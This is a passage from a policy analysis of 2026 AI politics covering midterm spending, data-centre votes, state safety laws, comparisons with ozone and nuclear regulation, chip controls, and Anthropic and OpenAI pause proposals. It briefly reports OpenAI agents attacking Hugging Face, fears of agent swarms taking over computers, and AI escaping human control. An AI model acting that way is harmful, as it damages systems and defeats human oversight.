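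Groups that wanted tighter rules had money too, though apparently much less. Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC allied with the Democrats, ran focus groups on data centre payments during the campaign. In February 2026 Anthropic, an AI company whose own products these groups wanted to regulate, said it would give $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

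Chow (2026) reports in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that the pro-AI super PACs struggled to turn their spending into victories. The campaign group Data Center Resistance claims that technology companies and their allies outspent residents by about 100 to 1 in the local contests and still lost nearly everywhere. The ratio comes from one of the sides, but money clearly did not decide those votes. Money may have more influence after an election, because a new senator who voted against a safety bill would upset few people who had based their vote on that issue and would avoid antagonizing a network with $100 million.

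### What governments did

On 29 September, five weeks before the election, Trump and executives from six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. At the event Mills covered, Nick Penniman, whose group Issue One campaigns for political reform, paraphrased the industry's attitude to regulation as "set rules for us, but don't really". The companies had their own reasons to sign after a summer of embarrassing incidents, so it is hard to say how much public concern contributed.

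Despite Sanders's bill, no federal law pauses or bans the development of advanced AI. In December 2025, Trump also signed an order seeking to limit states' own rules on AI (Fortune, 2025).

Some states had already gone further than Congress. In September 2025, California passed a law that requires the largest AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. New York's similar RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. These are the American laws that deal most directly with catastrophe, and legislators passed both before any town had held a referendum on data centres. Advocates working with officials did more to produce them than public pressure did. Laws passed this way are easier to repeal if few voters care about them. Transformer gives the example of President Biden's executive order on AI, which safety advocates counted as a success and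 Trump rescinded.

European governments have been moving towards weaker AI rules. A law that came into force in July 2026 postponed the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, until December 2027 and August 2028. Those duties mainly concern everyday harms. The delay shows that concern about such harms has not reliably led to regulation in Europe, but it is weak evidence of how Europe would treat a warning of extinction.

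Since the election, most of the political activity in the United States has been about data centres. The campaign group Conserve Ohio is collecting signatures for a state constitutional amendment to ban large ones, and The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) lists further votes in Arkansas and North Dakota in December. Sanders cited the November results in calling for a national ban. Developers can also build abroad, as Google plans to do with a $15 billion expansion of its data centres in Malaysia. Trump responded to the wider trend by threatening to penalise American companies that build data centres in other countries.

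The Cato Institute expects Democrats in Congress and the White House to block each other on broad AI regulation, and thinks they are more likely to agree on privacy or children's use of chatbots. If that is right, the next federal law will probably concern everyday harms. Penniman said at the same event that he understood the idea of starting with children but doubted there was time, and he asked for an agency that could evaluate AI systems before release. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, thought existing liability law could handle some specific harms but not an existential risk.

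### Where the chain breaks

Data centres and catastrophic risk fared differently on the four levels of traction described earlier. The table gives one indicator for each.

| Level | Data centres | Catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness | Candidates in both parties ran adverts about them | 69% said they had followed the companies' calls for a slowdown |
| Concern | 76% opposed one in their community | About a third strongly feared extinction |
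| Priority | 3% called them their most important issue | Under 1% said this of AI and data centres combined |
| Action | Opponents won 40 of 41 local votes | Small protests, state reporting laws, a voluntary accord |

The gap between concern and political priority is clearest for catastrophic risk. About one American in three was seriously worried about human extinction a few weeks before the election, according to the October survey that iDNES.cz describes, but hardly anyone named AI as the issue that mattered most.

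Data centres were also a low national priority, but people still acted on them. Voters choosing a senator have to weigh AI against grocery prices, immigration and a war, which matter more to them. A ballot question about one data centre doesn't require that comparison, so a concern that ranks 14th of 15 can win by 80 to 20. British shoppers could likewise reject GM food without weighing it against other political issues.

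Concern about catastrophic risk may therefore have led to little political action because ordinary people have had no direct decision to make about it. About half of American states let citizens put a proposal on the statewide ballot. Voters could be asked whether to require safety tests before a company trains its most capable models, and objections to a building, water use or electricity bills could not explain the result. Such a measure might get less support than the data centre measures, because Lundry found that support fell to about half when the question was about a procedure rather than something people could picture.

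## What changes when a few companies are the source of the risk

A handful of companies, often called frontier developers, train the most capable AI models. *Notes from the other existential risk*, written by a climate campaigner, mostly warns people in AI safety against repeating the climate movement's mistakes, such as relying on fear, but it also offers a reason for hope. Climate change has billions of emitters, while AI has a few leading laboratories and "a dozen or two states that matter, at least for now". With fewer people to persuade, campaigners could find AI easier to restrain.

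### Four dangers compared

How hard a danger is to restrain depends partly on how many actors are involved, but also on who loses from restraint, whether there is a substitute, and whether people see some of the harm before the worst of it.

| | Climate change | Nuclear weapons | Ozone-depleting chemicals | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How many must a rule bind? | Billions of fuel users, or a few dozen large producers | Nine nuclear-armed states, and others that could join them | A small number of chemical makers, and the countries they sell to | Perhaps half a dozen leading companies, and their close followers |
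| Who loses by restraint? | Producers, their workers, exporting states, people who pay more for energy | Governments that rely on the weapons to deter rivals | Manufacturers, and users who must replace equipment | Companies, investors, users, patients waiting for new drugs, governments that fear a rival |
| Is there a substitute? | For most electricity and cars, less so for steel and flying | Partly, in alliances and conventional forces | Yes, within a few years | Narrower AI for some uses, nothing for superintelligence |
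| Is harm visible first? | Yes, and it grows gradually | Yes, at Hiroshima and Nagasaki | Yes, as a measured hole in the ozone layer | Partly, in limited incidents such as the Hugging Face attack |

Ozone is the clearest success of the four. Refrigerators and spray cans used to contain chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), and in 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that these gases would destroy the ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported that the layer over Antarctica was thinning sharply every spring. Two years later governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, which every member of the United Nations has since joined. Countries have phased out nearly all the chemicals it covers.

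Phasing out CFCs was easier because few companies made them. DuPont, an American company, made about a quarter of the world's supply. It resisted regulation for years, but in 1986 it came out in favour of international limits, and in 1988 it promised to stop making CFCs. By then DuPont could expect to sell the replacements, and its customers could keep their refrigerators. Cheating could also be detected. In 2018 scientists found from air samples that someone was making a banned CFC again, and they later traced much of it to eastern China.

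AI development is concentrated in a few companies, but it shares little else on this list. A company that gives up one coolant can sell another, but no other product offers the benefits promised from superintelligence, such as cures for diseases. As the climate campaigner remarks, nobody claimed that fossil fuels would cure cancer. It is also impossible to detect a secret training run by sampling the air.

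Nuclear weapons show that having only a few actors behind a risk can make it easier to reduce but not to eliminate. The United States and Russia own almost nine in ten of the world's warheads, so two governments could negotiate most of the cuts that brought the total from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to about 12,000. But no treaty has led the nine nuclear-armed states to give up their weapons, because they have the most to lose by doing so.

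### Fossil fuels also come from a few producers

The billions of emitters in the climate comparison are people who burn fuel, but far fewer companies produce it. The Carbon Majors database, run by the think tank InfluenceMap, attributes emissions to the companies that extracted the coal, oil and gas or made the cement. According to figures it published in January 2026, 32 companies accounted for half of the world's fossil carbon dioxide emissions in 2024, down from 36 a year earlier.

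The small-number argument compares the consumers of fossil fuels with the producers of AI. A fairer comparison would be between a few dozen fuel companies and a handful of AI companies, or between billions of fuel users and hundreds of millions of chatbot users. AI is still more concentrated on these comparisons, but by a much smaller margin.

Climate change has been hard to restrain even though fossil fuel production is also concentrated, partly because customers can buy from someone else. If ExxonMobil stopped drilling, drivers would still need petrol, and other producers would pump more oil to supply them. Governments also own many of the largest producers and spend the revenue. How easily AI can be restrained therefore depends on how quickly someone else would take over if the leading companies stopped.

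### Chips as a second point of control

AI companies depend on an even smaller group of suppliers. Nvidia designs most of the chips that train advanced models, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only one that makes the machines for printing their finest patterns. A government can count chips more easily than it can check what people do with them, because chips are physical objects that cost tens of thousands of dollars each. A large training run also needs many of them, in buildings that use as much electricity as a town.

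The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022, and Dario Amodei supports three bills that would tighten the rules. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that one bill would require closer tracking of Nvidia chips sold abroad, and that legislators were negotiating to add the proposals to a defence bill that must pass before the end of 2026.

Control over chips has limits too. Chips that companies have already bought keep working, and better training methods get the same result from fewer of them. Export restrictions also give China a reason to build its own supply chain. Suppliers may not want to help either. Nvidia would get fewer orders if there were fewer new models, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagrees that the industry needs to slow down, according to UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*.

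### How long the concentration lasts

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, a 2024 paper by Jamie Bernardi and colleagues, argues that governments cannot rely for long on controlling developers. The first company to build a model with a new ability pays a great deal, but better chips and more efficient methods make that ability cheaper every year, so more developers can afford it. A rule has to bind all of them, and for some kinds of misuse, one developer outside the rule is enough to cause harm. *Notes from the other existential risk* quotes the paper's conclusion that control "becomes less feasible as the number of developers of advanced AI grows". Strict control also blocks useful applications.

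Bernardi and colleagues therefore want society to adapt as well, by reducing the harm that a given level of AI capability causes once it has spread. They divide the measures into avoiding harmful uses, defending against them, and remedying the damage afterwards. To limit the harm from AI-assisted attacks on hospitals, for example, a government could make them a serious crime and pursue the attackers, pay for hospitals to fix software weaknesses, and require backups that let doctors keep treating patients when the computers fail.

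Adaptation works better against misuse than against a superintelligence that nobody can switch off, since no backup helps if people have permanently lost control. It also takes time: hospitals, for example, take years to replace their computer systems. Adaptation therefore depends partly on the controls it is meant to supplement.

The number of developers who can reach any fixed level of capability keeps growing, and a model can be good enough to help someone design a pathogen without being the best in the world. The argument therefore holds even if only a few companies continue to lead the field, which may well happen because the cost of training the very best model keeps rising.

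Nuclear weapons are the main counterexample. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, but more than 60 years later only nine do. Making enriched uranium or plutonium is still slow, expensive and hard to hide, and most countries have signed a treaty that lets inspectors in. By contrast, anyone can download an open-weight AI model, because its developer has published the trained parameters. The developer cannot recall it, and users can remove its safeguards.

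### A worked example: only the leaders pause

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated on 29 May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the leading closed ones, which developers keep on their own servers, by four months on average since January 2026. The gap was 8 points on an index that combines many tests into one score. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* credits the estimate to Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson.

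Suppose every leading closed developer stopped improving its models on 1 January, while open-weight developers, four months behind, continued at their usual pace. The open-weight developers would catch up around 1 May, and the leaders would then have to start again or be overtaken. The pause would have delayed the most capable AI in the world by about four months.

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) argued that "even an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if companies used the time to make their models safer. The pause Amodei wanted is three to six times as long as the four months in the example. For it to last that long, the followers would also have to slow down, to between a third and a sixth of their usual pace.

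The followers could take longer than four months, partly because they learn from the leaders, for instance by training models on a better model's answers, which researchers call distillation. If the leaders released nothing new, the followers would have nothing better to copy. A LessWrong commenter replying to StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* thinks that Anthropic and OpenAI have already made distillation much harder for Chinese companies. The lag also depends on the test. In Epoch AI's test of whether models can follow the assembly of IKEA furniture from photos, open-weight models trailed by about seven months.

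The gap in points also suggests a wait longer than four months. Epoch AI compares the 8-point gap to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. Moonshot, a Chinese company among the followers, gained 6 points in five and a half months, from 145.6 with a model from November 2025 to 151.6 with one from April 2026. At that rate, 8 points would take about seven months. The two estimates differ because progress comes in jumps. The lag in months is the time since the leaders had the followers' present score, and the leaders may have moved well past that score with a single release. The seven-month estimate rests on two scores with wide margins of error, so it shows only that the four-month figure is not firm.

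Other things could shorten the wait. Impatient customers, investors and researchers might move to companies still improving their models. Someone could steal a leader's model, which would close the gap immediately. Developers may also have better models than the ones they have released. Epoch AI's earlier estimate of the lag was three months, so the lag has not been shrinking steadily, but it has been short in each estimate.

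If only one leader paused, its closest rivals would be other closed developers. StanislavKrym quotes Amodei as saying that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart", and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Amodei's estimate of the lead over Chinese models is longer than Epoch's. He may be thinking of performance at real work, where the gap can be larger than on tests because developers often train their models on the kinds of questions that tests contain.

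The example simplifies by treating equal scores as equal danger. A follower with the same overall score could be better or worse at hacking. It could also be more dangerous at the same level of ability if its weights are open, because the developer cannot monitor users or withdraw the model if something goes wrong.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI have proposed

Amodei used to think that a pause made little sense. He wrote in his September essay that models in 2023 were too weak to deceive anyone or act on their own, so studying their safety would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up the development of better AI and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over computers across the whole internet and do hundreds of billions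 of dollars of damage.

Amodei proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step, but the other two were beyond its control. Amodei noted that some forms of coordination between companies were legally difficult without government support.

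On 30 November both Anthropic and OpenAI went further. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", but wanted to slow down enough to get through what he called the most treacherous stretch of the journey. Anthropic had delayed the start of pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training, for its next model from November until at least January. According to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*, it would also wait 14 days after training any model that advanced the frontier before using it for research on more capable ones. Amodei also asked Congress to make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days.

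These delays may slow AI progress less than they seem to. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, calculated their effect with a model of AI progress built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The six-week delay in pretraining pushed back dangerous capabilities by only two to three days because research continued in the meantime, though Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. If Anthropic kept to the 14-day wait from now on, full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later. A legally required wait of 60 to 90 days would delay it by about two months, and would delay the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months.

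These are middle estimates from a very uncertain forecast, and Lifland and his colleagues want a full pause, so they have a reason to find smaller steps inadequate. But the reasoning does not depend on the exact numbers. UA.News reports that Amodei acknowledged in a note that smaller-scale research was continuing and would make up for part of the delay.

Outsiders also have to take Anthropic's word for it. *Same Song, New Ticker*, from the newsletter Tech Trenches, points out that nobody outside the company had seen the original November date, and that in October Anthropic had already listed a delay of "more than a month" for investors among the risks of buying its shares. It still accepts that something was delayed, since a false statement to investors carries legal risk. Outside evaluators could settle such doubts if they were free to publish their findings, and Amodei says Anthropic has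 begun working with some.

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed "evolving limits" on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence. A company would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each of several thresholds. They wrote that even perfectly aligned AI, meaning AI that does what its makers intend, may be "beyond our control" if it is far beyond human understanding. They also said OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gave up human control.

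OpenAI suggests using perplexity, along with other tests, to measure where the thresholds lie. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text, and a lower score means a better prediction. Calculating it takes little computing power, but laboratories do it in different ways. UA.News reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits this makes their figures hard to compare. The companies would have to agree on a shared measure before they could agree on where to stop.

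The two plans differ most over who enforces them. Amodei wants a law that lets the government block dangerous models. OpenAI calls for common standards but does not say what the government should do, or what would happen to a company that ignored them. It complains that pausing alone, as it did in September, has "a real competitive cost", which is a good argument for enforceable rules.

### A face for the risk

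A danger that comes from a few companies is also easier to picture, or to objectify in Moscovici's sense, because people can connect it with well-known figures, above all Altman, Amodei and Elon Musk. Oil executives contribute to climate change, but so does nearly everyone who drives or flies, and some Swedes, as mentioned earlier, said "we" were to blame. Most people do not train AI models, so they can blame those who do without blaming themselves. That fits the tendency of recent decades to hold the powerful responsible for dangers.

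Linking AI risk to particular people and companies has practical advantages, since a senator can summon a chief executive to a hearing and a grieving family can sue a company. But a focus on a few men can hide the competition between their companies. If Altman resigned, OpenAI's rivals would still be a few months behind or ahead, and his successor would feel the same pressure to compete. Fortune (2026) describes Anthropic and OpenAI as competing to appear more attentive to safety while trying not to slow down so much that customers leave for a more capable product.

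Unusually, the people running these companies also warn about the risk. Oil and tobacco companies disputed evidence of harm. When an AI executive says that his product might escape human control, listeners have no familiar category for him. He could be a whistleblower, a salesman or a businessman who wants to keep competitors out. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) mentions critics who treat such warnings as a sales tactic and accuse Anthropic of "doom marketing". Their accusation resembles the claim, discussed earlier, that extinction warnings serve the industry.

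In his November essay, Amodei says the size of the risk depends on the choices of the people who build AI, so he rejects the idea that building it is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. This fits DAIR's demand that accountability should lie with the builders. But it also makes a careful builder the remedy, and Anthropic presents itself as one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts without argument that good practice can make the risk very small.

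Most Americans do not seem to trust AI companies to manage the risk by themselves. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll of September 2026, reported by The Straits Times, 73% worried that the companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society. Many lacked confidence that the companies could regulate themselves, and most wanted federal officials to play a major role in setting safety standards.

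These answers concern the companies' conduct and do not show whether people believe their warnings. Someone can distrust a company and still believe it when it admits that its product is dangerous. In court, people often give extra weight to a statement that harms the person who makes it. But many people may not see the warnings as harmful to the companies, especially since Anthropic's shares rose on the day of Amodei's November essay. Engagious's tests cannot show how much the speaker matters, because the script that dropped the executives also added the Hugging Face attack. Researchers could find out by giving people the same warning attributed to different speakers, such as a chief executive, a former employee and a university scientist.

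### Whether emergency powers would restrain the companies or entrench them

With so few companies, an emergency order would be easy to write, because a government could name the half-dozen largest developers and tell them to stop. President Biden took a milder step in his 2023 executive order, which used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that gives presidents wide powers over industry, to make companies report their largest training runs. Trump could remove this requirement without Congress because Biden had imposed it by executive order.

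The case for such powers is that the companies cannot easily restrain one another. A company that slows down alone loses customers. If competitors agree to slow down, they may break antitrust laws, and UA.News reports that OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether such an agreement would be legal. A government order solves both problems because it binds every company at once, so none has to trust a rival. The White House Accord solves neither because companies can ignore it.

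Critics fear that the companies would end up writing the rules. In 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear to pursue regulatory capture, which means getting a regulator to serve the companies it oversees. A large company can afford lawyers, auditors and safety tests that a small one cannot. According to UA.News, Amodei wants the rules to cover only companies at or near the frontier, but would let a regulator set the threshold. Start-ups and open-weight developers therefore cannot yet tell whether the rules would cover them.

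A dispute from June 2026 shows how a safety measure can also handicap competitors. Anthropic had limited what its model Fable 5 would do for people developing advanced AI. If a researcher used it to build a rival model, a less capable one took over (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic did not tell users about the switch at first, but agreed to make it visible after complaints. Jeremy Howard, who co-founded the research group Fast.ai, suggested instead that the company with the best model should promise not to use it for frontier research, while everyone else should be free to do so, so that the frontier would not advance.

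Howard's rule would put the burden of restraint on the leading company, but it would help competitors catch up and might leave more companies with dangerous models. Anthropic's 14-day wait is a small step toward this rule, since it applies to the company's own use of its best models.

The economist Alex Tabarrok thinks the fear of capture is exaggerated in this case. According to UA.News, his view is that capture usually happens slowly and out of sight, whereas the whole country is arguing about AI, and that business loses influence as an issue becomes more important politically. That would be more reassuring if voters gave AI a higher priority. Most want stricter rules, but hardly any call AI their most important issue, and few, unlike the companies' lobbyists, will read the definition of a covered company in a federal regulation.

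The design of the rule matters more than whether anyone calls it an emergency measure. If a government froze every developer at its present level, the leaders would keep their lead and their customers while saving the cost of the next model. UA.News cites Reed Albergotti, an editor at Semafor, who thinks a slowdown would benefit the laboratories financially because each new model costs so much more than the last. A freeze could therefore reduce the danger and still make the companies richer. A waiting period sets the leaders back more than the followers, because a better model gives its owner an advantage in research. Licences with high fixed costs burden small companies most and could have almost no effect on the leaders.

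Emergency powers also give officials discretion, and a president who could halt any model might spare the companies that supported him. Amodei wants "a well-defined administrative process" to prevent arbitrary and secret decisions. Lifland doubts that rules can remove disputed judgements, because nobody can yet measure the risks reliably, but he prefers the government's judgement to the companies'. As further safeguards, Amodei's essay, as quoted by Mowshowitz, says that states should be free in most areas to pass stricter laws and that a company that follows the federal rules should still be liable if its carelessness causes harm.

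With those protections and an expiry date for the powers, I think a government would be more likely to restrain the companies than to entrench them.

### Rivalry with China

The leading companies are few, but they work in two countries that distrust each other. In June 2026, according to TRT World, Anthropic said that a real pause would require several companies in several countries, above all the United States and China, to stop at the same time under rules that everyone could verify. Two governments can reach an agreement more easily than 190 can, but each would also gain more from breaking it, because the one that cheated might end up with the most powerful technology in the world and only one rival.

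Without an agreement, the United States can slow down only while its lead lasts. Amodei says this lead is rarely more than 6 to 12 months, so the shorter of the delays he wanted in September would use it up. Lifland thinks that making superintelligence safe would take many years of slower progress, which no American lead could cover. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try to negotiate a slowdown. If China refused, the United States would resume, but only as fast as necessary to stay ahead.

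Amodei would rather keep the lead while seeking China's cooperation on safety, so he supports tighter chip controls. These would slow the followers, as the four-month example requires, but they also put pressure on the Chinese government, whose agreement he needs. Chinese officials could reasonably suspect that an American proposal to slow down was another way to hold them back. China's support for open-weight models adds to the difficulty, because each release gives a capable model to people neither government controls.

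Climate campaigners have misjudged China before. *Notes from the other existential risk* recalls that many saw the country as a wrecker after it refused binding targets and contributed to the collapse of the Copenhagen summit in 2009. China now makes over 80 percent of the world's solar panels and installs more renewable power than all other countries combined. The essay also mentions early signs that China is taking AI safety seriously, such as its revised governance framework, but cautions against trusting China without verification.

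The precedent gives reason for hope about China, but less reason to expect countries to refrain from building superintelligence. China could slow the growth of its emissions by building and selling something profitable, much as DuPont could sell a new coolant. A country that agreed not to build superintelligence would have no such product to sell, and would have to rely on inspectors to check whether its rival was keeping the same promise.
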